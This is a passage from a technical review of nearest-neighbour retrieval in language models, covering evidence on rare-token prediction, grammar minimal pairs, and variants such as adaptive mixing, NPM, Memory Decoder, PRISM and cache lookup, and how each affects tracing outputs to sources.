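Retrieval improved accuracy on low-frequency items in all six comparisons. The average gain was 14.0 percentage points for the child-speech model, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 16.6, and 15.3 points for GPT-2 XL. On high-frequency items, the child-speech model's accuracy changed by an average of −1.3 points, which is compatible with no change, and GPT-2 XL gained 1.7 points.

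The gap between common and rare words narrowed in every case but never closed. It fell from 48 points to 25 for relative clauses in GPT-2 XL, but only from 24 to 19 for questions.

GPT-2 XL's starting accuracy of 0.41 on relative clauses is worse than guessing, so the model usually preferred the wrong sentence. In some of these items, a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would consistently get them wrong.

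Liu and Kim chose their main settings partly because those settings gave broad gains on low-frequency items, and they report results on the same items, so the gains probably look somewhat larger than they would on new items. Low-frequency items also had much more room for improvement, so the benefit may depend on how hard an item is for the base model rather than on word frequency. Comparing common-word and rare-word items with the same starting accuracy would separate the two effects.

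### Similar structure and the number of neighbours

To examine which retrieved examples helped, Liu and Kim next replaced the usual keys with GloVe and fastText vectors, which represent a word's meaning without regard to its sentence. Retrieval with these keys usually left accuracy at or below the base model's. The exception was a small gain for GPT-2 XL on low-frequency relative clauses. The model started below 50% there, so anything that made its choices more random would also have raised its score.

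They then used a grammatical parser to check whether each retrieved sequence contained the construction being tested. On low-frequency items, retrieving sequences without the construction made no significant difference for agreement or questions in either model, but retrieving sequences with it raised accuracy significantly in all six comparisons. Randomly chosen examples with the construction did at least as well as the most similar examples without it.

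What counts as a match differs between tests. For subject–verb agreement, any sequence with a subject and a finite verb counts, which includes almost every complete sentence, so the comparison may largely be between sentences and fragments. Relative clauses are more distinctive. Only 15% of the child-speech model's neighbours for low-frequency items contained one, compared with 70% for GPT-2 XL. Liu and Kim caution that this difference could reflect the contents of the datastore as well as the quality of the search.

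In all six low-frequency comparisons, using 16 neighbours (k = 16) gave better accuracy than using 1 or 1,024. Liu and Kim suggest that several examples provide more evidence than one, while a thousand include many that are irrelevant.

This seems to conflict with Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that perplexity kept improving up to k = 1,024, but perplexity and minimal pairs measure different things. A distant neighbour can improve perplexity just because it holds the target, whereas a minimal-pair result depends only on the difference between the two sentences, which distant neighbours can obscure.

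### How both results can be true

A sentence can become easier to judge even as its rare words become harder to predict. Suppose a pair contrasts "The heron that the boys saw was asleep" with the same sentence containing "were". The base model gives "was" a probability of 0.20 and "were" 0.30, because "boys" is the nearer noun. The neighbours come from sentences with similar structure and give "was" 0.50 and "were" 0.10. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

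was: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.275
were: 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.250

Retrieval has corrected the choice, leaving aside any effect on the last word. If no neighbour holds "heron", its probability falls by a quarter. That loss is the same in both sentences, so it cancels out of the score.

In this example, retrieval helps with a common target among rare words, which fits the finding that common targets benefit from it. Many test items have this form, including some question items that contrast a word like "who" with "that". Others change a noun instead, so the explanation can't cover every item.

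Tram needs a different explanation, because Ye and colleagues counted rare tokens that the system actually wrote. The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Ye and colleagues | Nishida and colleagues | Liu and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is rare | Target token | Target token | Content words of the sentence, on average |
| k | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| λ | 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stored keys | Uncompressed | Compressed to 64 bytes | Faiss index, compression not stated |
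| Datastore | Base model's training summaries | Wikipedia articles new to the base model | Described as training text; no corpus named for GPT-2 XL |
| Measure | Correct rare tokens in generated summaries | Mean probability of the target | Choice between two sentences |
| Effect of retrieval | More correct rare tokens | Lower probability | Higher accuracy |

The strength of the base model may matter most for Tram. Its base model was trained only on tens of thousands of code summaries, so it had learned very little about a token that occurred once in them. GPT-2 XL was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text and already predicted "intoxicated" with an average probability of 0.518, which leaves retrieval far less to add. No one has tested this by running the same frequency analysis on a weak and a strong base model with one datastore. The 2025 study used three sizes of GPT-2, but all were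 trained on the same web text.

Another likely cause is how similar the datastore is to the test text. Tram's training and test summaries come from the same collections, where stock phrases recur, while Nishida and colleagues deliberately chose unusual articles. Retrieval improved overall perplexity by two thirds less on the new split, which supports this explanation, but that result isn't broken down by token frequency. Repeating the frequency analysis on the original WikiText-103 split would be a simple way to test the explanation.

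λ can't explain why the mean probability fell, because it affects only the size of the change and not its direction. It could explain some of Tram's success. Suppose the neighbours give a rare token 0.9, and the base model gives it almost nothing while giving a competitor 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the rare token wins by 0.45 to 0.25. With λ = 0.25, it loses by 0.225 to 0.375, assuming no neighbour holds the competitor. Ye and colleagues varied λ but reported only overall summary quality.

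Researchers have tested only one difference between the conflicting studies, the number of neighbours (k), with rare words on both sides. Changing k altered the size of the benefit in the grammar tests, but rare targets did worse than under the base model at both k = 16 and k = 1,024, so it can't explain the conflict alone. No one has tested the effect of compression on rare tokens. The most promising explanation for the grammar results, that the gains come from common words in rare surroundings, is also untested. Liu and Kim could check it by reporting how retrieval changed the probability of each word in their sentences.

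### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either frequency analysis on a model larger than GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. The overall perplexity result does replicate. Cao and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on WikiText-103 with λ = 0.25:

| Base model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24.89 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 18.29 | 12.95 |
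| GPT-2 Large | 15.80 | 12.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 |

The figures for GPT-2 XL are close to the 14.37 and 10.74 that Nishida and colleagues got on the original split. Retrieval helps less as the base model improves, but we can't tell from this what happens to rare tokens. A stronger model may predict them well enough without retrieval, or they may be the tokens for which retrieval still helps.

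Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported the largest related experiment in *Memory Decoder at Scale*. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model to compute retrieval distributions for a corpus of 207 billion tokens, and trained separate networks to imitate those distributions. Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter network to a base model of the same size raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 36.30 to 37.79. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.00% to 15.13%.

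These networks don't search the datastore when they run, and benchmark scores don't measure rare tokens separately. The networks may also imitate retrieval least accurately on rare tokens. In a test on biology text, the top prediction of a smaller network of this kind matched the retrieval distribution's top token 87% of the time, and its errors came mainly where that distribution was spread over many tokens.

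Measuring hit rates as a datastore grows would show whether finding a rare token depends on its number of entries or its share of all entries. At the same relative frequency, a token with 6 entries in a datastore of 117 million would have more than 10,000 in one of 207 billion. In the smaller datastore, a search with k = 1,024 usually finds tokens with that many entries. In the larger one, however, the entries for every other token would have multiplied by the same factor, and they would compete for the same 1,024 places.

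## Changes to the lookup and their effect on rare tokens and the trace

The standard lookup often misses rare tokens, and even when it finds them, it tends to give other tokens more weight. A different algorithm could make rare tokens easier to find, or rely less on the neighbours when the search has probably failed. Some of the changes below also affect the trace, and one removes it.

### A mixing weight for each token

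The 2019 design uses the same λ for every token, although some searches return close matches and others return nothing relevant. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* describes a system that sets λ for each token based on the similarity between the query and its closest neighbour. The researchers sorted the predictions in the WikiText-103 validation set by this similarity, divided them into 32 groups of equal size, and found the best λ for each group. For a new token, the system finds the group that its similarity falls into and uses that group's λ.

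Varying λ lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. The improvement was much smaller on a collection of books, from 43.93 to 43.58, where the base model's perplexity was 50.95. Varying λ also made shorter lists of neighbours good enough, and these give a trace that is much easier to read. On the WikiText-103 validation set, 64 neighbours with a varying λ gave a perplexity of 15.90, slightly better than the 16.06 from 1,024 neighbours with a fixed λ.

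The final probability still splits exactly into parts, as long as the display shows the λ for each token. But the effect of deleting an entry is harder to work out. Deleting the closest neighbour can change λ as well as the weights, because the next closest may fall into a different group.

The study sorted its results by part of speech, not by token frequency, and varying λ could help or hurt rare tokens. λ could range from 0.05 to 0.95. When the search misses the target, a λ of 0.05 adds 0.05 nats to the loss, compared with 0.29 for the usual λ of 0.25 and 3.0 for a λ of 0.95. A varying λ therefore protects rare tokens only if the closest neighbour tends to be far away when the search misses them.

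A close neighbour can contain the wrong word. In one example from the books, a passage describes theatres "thronged from pit to gallery". The closest stored passage describes a theatre "crowded from pit to dome", and the first neighbour containing "gallery" ranked sixth.

The same study tested how much retrieval depends on long stretches of shared wording. The researchers ignored stored tokens in a 200-token window around every sequence of eight or more tokens that appeared in both the datastore and the evaluation text. On WikiText-103, perplexity with a fixed λ rose from 16.12 to 18.05, losing about three quarters of the gain over the base model. For the books, only about 15% of the gain was lost.

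The n-gram model that Khandelwal and colleagues tried helped far less, but it uses only the last few words. A passage that shares eight words in a row with the text may be a near-copy of a whole paragraph, and removing the 200-token window also removes the rest of that paragraph. Much of the benefit on Wikipedia therefore comes from passages whose resemblance to the text is easy to see. Once these passages were gone, varying λ lowered perplexity only from 18.05 to 18.03.

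*Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also varies the number of neighbours. In one example, the search ranks the correct word, "spreadsheet", near the top. With 32 neighbours, however, the system writes "table" because more of the neighbours hold that word. Using fewer neighbours would fix this case but make other predictions worse.

Their system retrieves up to K neighbours and passes a small network their distances and the number of different tokens among the closest one, two, three and so on. The network assigns a probability to each option of using 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or more neighbours, up to K, where 0 means relying on the base model alone. The system then averages the predictions from all the options, weighted by these probabilities.

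Suppose the closest of four neighbours holds "spreadsheet" and has a weight of 0.4, and the other three hold "table" and have weights of 0.2 each. With a fixed k of 4, "table" leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If the network gives a probability of 0.5 to using one neighbour, 0.3 to using four and 0.2 to using none, the neighbours contribute

spreadsheet: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62
table: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

and the base model supplies the remaining 0.2. These contributions still add up exactly, so the system can produce a full trace.

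Across four subject areas, the base model averaged 35.02 BLEU. Standard retrieval averaged 45.32 with 8 neighbours but only 44.00 with 32, while the adaptive system averaged 47.03 with 8 and 46.97 with 32. On software texts, the adaptive system beat standard retrieval even when its network was trained on only 100 sentences. It was also less affected by an unsuitable datastore. When medical texts were translated using a datastore of software translations, standard retrieval lowered the score from 39.99 to 25.82, while the adaptive system lowered it to 37.78.

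Zheng and colleagues report only BLEU and don't measure accuracy on rare words separately, so "spreadsheet" is only an illustration. The network's inputs don't include token frequency. Rare tokens often have neighbours that hold many different tokens, and the network may respond as it would to a failed search, by relying more on the base model. This avoids harm but also gives up the chance to recover a rare word. Nishida and colleagues point out that adaptive methods like these don't explicitly address rare tokens.

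There is some theory on how much to rely on similar contexts. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, consider a context that has occurred n times, a vocabulary of d tokens, and a similar context whose next-token distribution is already known. Let Δ be the extra log-loss per token from using the similar context's distribution in place of the true one. They prove that a suitable mixture of the two sources has an expected extra loss of at most about

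min((d − 1) / 2n, Δ)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a Δ of 1 nat, the first term becomes the smaller one only after the context has occurred about 25,000 times. Below that, the similar context gives the better guarantee. This supports borrowing from neighbours when a context is rare, but the guarantee averages over all next tokens, so it doesn't show that predictions of rare tokens improve. The experiments on real text also used bigram models, which predict each token from the one before it.

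### Weighting neighbours by rarity

Nishida and colleagues suggest two remedies aimed directly at rare tokens, but report no results for either. The first is to weight target tokens by inverse document frequency, a measure from search engines that gives rare terms more influence. They don't specify a formula. A simple version would multiply each neighbour's weight by

ln(N / n)

where N is the number of entries in the datastore and n is the number that hold the neighbour's token, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

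In their datastore, this factor would be 16.8 for "FreeBSD", 7.5 for "song", and 3.0 for a token that makes up 5% of the text. When the search found "FreeBSD", the neighbours gave it an average probability of 0.056. If we treat this average as a single case and assume that all the other neighbours held tokens as common as the 5% token, the new weights would raise it to about 0.25, still below the base model's average of 0.32. Reweighting can't help at the 48% of positions where the search missed the word.

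A stronger correction that divides each weight by n would give a "FreeBSD" neighbour about 11,000 times the weight of a "song" neighbour at the same distance. One irrelevant rare neighbour could then outweigh all the others, so predictions of common tokens would probably suffer.

The second suggestion is Zipfian whitening. Whitening shifts and rescales a set of vectors so that their average is zero and they vary equally in every direction. The Zipfian version was designed for collections with one vector per word, and weights each word by its frequency when computing the average and variation. Whitening the keys and queries would change the distances between them, so unlike reweighting, it could help the search find tokens it now misses. But a datastore already contains one key for every occurrence of a token, so ordinary whitening would also weight tokens by frequency, and it isn't clear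 what the Zipfian version would add.

Liu and Kim also propose giving more weight to rare or informative examples, by analogy with theories that the hippocampus prioritises new or rewarding experiences. They didn't test this either. The related work they cite found benefits from treating training examples unequally, but it didn't study retrieval or word frequency. Weighting by token rarity might even reduce the gains on their grammar tests, because those tests often depend on common words such as "was" and "were", and the change would shift weight from these words to rarer neighbours.

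Tracing would still be possible under all of these proposals. The trace would show the corrected weights and could list the correction factor beside each neighbour.

### Predicting only by retrieval

A more radical change is to drop the base model's prediction altogether. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced NPM, which has no fixed output vocabulary and fills a blank in a sentence with a phrase from a reference corpus. It can produce any phrase in the corpus, however rare the phrase is and however many tokens it contains.

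An encoder first computes a vector for every token in the corpus. For a sentence with a blank, it computes two query vectors, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for the end. NPM searches for each separately and scores each candidate phrase by adding up

exp(similarity at the start) + exp(similarity at the end)

over all the places where the phrase occurs. For "Hagios Demetrios is located in" followed by a blank, it finds "Thessaloniki", which its tokenizer splits into four pieces.

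Unlike the standard lookup, NPM learns its vectors specifically for retrieval. During training, Min and colleagues blanked out phrases that also appeared in another sequence in the same training batch. The encoder learned to place the blank's vectors close to those of the other occurrence and far from those of different phrases. On nine classification tasks, NPM averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for GPT-2, an ordinary language model, when it relied on retrieval alone. However, NPM also differs from GPT-2 in that it reads the text after the blank.

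The researchers measured rarity by the number of times the tokenizer splits a name, since tokenizers tend to split rare words. On two sets of factual questions, NPM's advantage over its competitors was larger for names with more splits. This is evidence about rare names, but the number of splits is only a rough substitute for a frequency count, because a long, fairly common name may be split into more pieces than a short, rare one.

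A stricter test asked the models to translate names from English into languages with non-Latin scripts. All the models in the table could use passages found by BM25:

| Model | Languages in training | Size relative to NPM | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | English | 1 | 52.4% |
| OPT 13B | English | 37 | 24.6% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 20 | 26.0% |
| mT5 XL | 101 | 11 | 56.6% |

NPM did more than twice as well as OPT despite being far smaller. English Wikipedia articles often give a foreign name in its original script, so NPM can copy a word that it could hardly have learned to spell. This is some of the clearest evidence that retrieval can produce very rare words, but it applies only to a task where the answer is a phrase to copy.

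For the factual questions, NPM searched only the three passages ranked highest by BM25, an ordinary word-matching method. Without this step, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 34.5% to 16.1%. Names are easy to match word for word, so BM25 may compensate for the difficulty of finding rare tokens by vector distance.

Because NPM has no base model in the mixture, every phrase it produces comes from identifiable places in the corpus. Replacing the corpus also changes its answers. Switching to a newer copy of Wikipedia raised accuracy from 2.9% to 17.5% on questions whose answers had changed between 2019 and 2022. But the encoder's weights still determine which passages match, and a matching passage may not contain the fact being asked about. The passage that supplied "Thessaloniki" calls Saint Demetrius the city's patron saint. This makes the answer plausible, but the passage doesn't give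 the church's location.

NPM fills blanks and doesn't write continuous text, so it can't replace a system like Tram. A language model without a fixed vocabulary would also give zero probability to any word missing from its corpus. Storing the vectors for English Wikipedia took 1.4 terabytes of disk space and 70 gigabytes of memory.

### A network that imitates the search

Memory Decoder goes in the opposite direction by keeping the predictions and discarding the stored examples. Cao and colleagues first run the lookup for every position in a corpus, leaving out each position's own entry, and save the retrieval distributions. They then train a small Transformer to reproduce them. Its loss at each position is

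½ × KL(R ‖ M) + ½ × (−ln M(target))

where R is the retrieval distribution and M is the network's prediction. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far M is from R, and the second is the ordinary log-loss. When the system runs, it mixes M with the base model's prediction and doesn't search at all.

The network learns little from the imitation term about a rare token that the search has missed. The term is a sum over tokens, each weighted by its retrieval probability, so a missed token contributes nothing to it, and the network can learn that token only from the ordinary loss. Wei and colleagues, who scaled the method up in 2026, also deleted very small retrieval probabilities to save space, which could remove some rare tokens that the search did find.

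Cao and colleagues compared several methods on WikiText-103. Both small networks have 124 million parameters:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, perplexity | GPT-2 XL, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| Retrieval | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Small network with ordinary training | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| Small network trained to imitate retrieval | 13.36 | 10.93 |
| Training the whole base model further | 14.76 | 10.16 |

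Learning from the retrieval distributions clearly helped, because the same small network did worse with ordinary training. The comparison with retrieval is less fair, because the researchers tuned the mixing weight for the imitating network (0.80 for GPT-2 Small and 0.55 for GPT-2 XL) but left the weight for retrieval at 0.25. A higher weight would probably have helped retrieval too, since the articles were new to GPT-2.

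The paper's evidence for "long-tail knowledge" is two chosen predictions, the "Jacobi" and "1906" cases described earlier. The network gave these targets probabilities of 0.689 and 0.987, far higher than those from the search it had learned to imitate, so imitation alone can't explain the result. The network may have memorised these passages if they were in its training text. The paper reports no results by token frequency.

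The network is faster than a search. In one test, the base model took 1.28 times as long with the network added and 2.17 times as long with retrieval added. But users lose the trace, because they can see how much of a token's probability came from the network but not which examples it learned that prediction from. The same is true of Wei and colleagues' MLP Memory, which takes the base model's context vector as its input. Deleting a passage is also harder, because the network would have to unlearn it.

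The second output layer that Xu and colleagues trained to replace the datastore has the same drawback. Such systems can match or exceed the average benefit of retrieval, but they lose the interpretability claimed for it.

### Prototypes instead of individual examples

PRISM, a family of language models from the company Guide Labs, traces predictions to groups of similar training examples. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, describe each group by a prototype, a vector that the model learns during training. The version with 1.6 billion parameters has 16,384 of them. At each step, the model compares its context vector z with all the prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and writes

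z = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + r

where p₁, p₂, … are the selected prototypes, α₁, α₂, … are their weights, and r is the residual, the part of the vector that they don't capture. The last layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token splits into a part from each prototype and a part from the residual.

This split is exact for any set of prototypes, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. The parts always add up to the original vector, so the split also leaves the model's prediction unchanged at the moment of writing. The prototypes matter because training pulls them towards real examples and penalises a large residual. They explain more about a token when its residual is smaller.

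The parts are also harder to interpret than those in a nearest-neighbour trace because they add up to a token's score before softmax, not to its probability. If one prototype adds 2 to the scores of both "sin" and "cos", it contributes a lot to each score but doesn't affect which token is more likely.

To show what a prototype represents, the system lists the training passages that activate it most strongly. These passages illustrate a pattern, and deleting one wouldn't change the output unless the model were retrained. Ley and Adebayo found that scanning about 1% of the training data was enough to find highly similar passages. This works for common patterns, but it would probably miss a passage that occurs only once.

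PRISM's reported validation loss is within 5% of that of ordinary models. For the largest model, loss rose 4%, from 2.724 to 2.837 nats, which raised perplexity by 12%, from about 15.2 to 17.1. Average benchmark accuracy fell from 45.8% to 44.7%. PRISM's trace thus comes with slightly worse predictions, whereas retrieval usually improves perplexity.

These results don't measure rare tokens separately, but the design suggests their traces will be less informative. Ley and Adebayo note that rare tokens "need not be forced through the prototype dictionary" because the residual can handle them. More than half of the prototypes represent word fragments and grammar, and about 5% (roughly 800) represent named entities. The trace for a rare surname may therefore consist of a general pattern for names and a large residual.

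### Searching the model's own cache

A Transformer caches a key and a value for each token it processes. At later tokens, attention searches these keys and combines the matching values. The cache normally covers a limited context window, but *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) extends it to documents of up to a million tokens without changing the model's weights.

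The system keeps the latest 8,192 tokens in the cache as usual and moves older keys and values to the computer's main memory. It also builds an index of rare words, with the last 16 occurrences of each and the sentences around them. When a request arrives, the system looks up its rare words and puts the saved keys and values of the matching sentences back into the cache before the model reads the request. If the model later writes another rare word, the system fetches the sentences for that word, then processes the request and the partial answer again.

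A word counts as rare if its log-loss is above 15 nats under a running model of the document, which is a probability below about 0.3 per million. Rare words are search terms here, whereas in a datastore they are values to predict. The system can use a rare word to find a passage only after the word appears in the request or the model has written it. To produce a new rare word, the system must therefore use a different rare word to find the sentence that contains it.

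This works well when the question includes the name of the item to be found. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long document and asked for it by name, and the system answered correctly in 99 or 100 of 100 cases, at lengths from 32,000 to a million tokens. On RULER, a set of 13 long-document tasks, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 70.8 with the new method at about 128,000 tokens and 69.9 with ordinary attention over the whole text. Mistral-7B did worse with the new method at 32,000 tokens, scoring 67.8 instead of 75.5.

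These scores don't separate target tokens by frequency. A seven-digit code is unique, but its digits are common, so copying it correctly doesn't show that the model can predict rare tokens. The method also depends heavily on exact words. When a question only described the hidden item, accuracy was 95% when the item was near the question but between 0% and 16% at the longer distances, even for a model with 70 billion parameters.

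The system can list the sentences it put back into the cache and the rare word that led to each one. A rare word is an easier explanation for a match to understand than a distance between two vectors. But the model combines the retrieved values with everything else across many layers, so the list doesn't show how much each sentence contributed to the output's probability. To find out whether a sentence mattered, someone would have to remove it and run the model again. The list also covers only sentences from the document or conversation, not the model's training text.

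### The six changes and the two claims

| Change | Evidence on rare tokens | Tracing an output |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight or number of neighbours varies by token | Not measured separately | Exact, if the display includes the weights used for each token |
| Rarity weights or whitening | Proposals without results | Would remain exact |
| Prediction by retrieval alone | Larger advantage for names with more pieces, and 52.4% correct on names in other scripts | To places in the corpus, with no base-model share, but only for filling blanks |
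| Network that imitates the search | Two chosen examples | To the network as a whole, not to stored examples |
| Learned prototypes | Not measured separately | To groups of examples, plus an unexplained residual |
| Lookup in the model's own cache | Rare words serve as search terms, and the scores don't separate rare targets | To the sentences added, without their shares of the probability |
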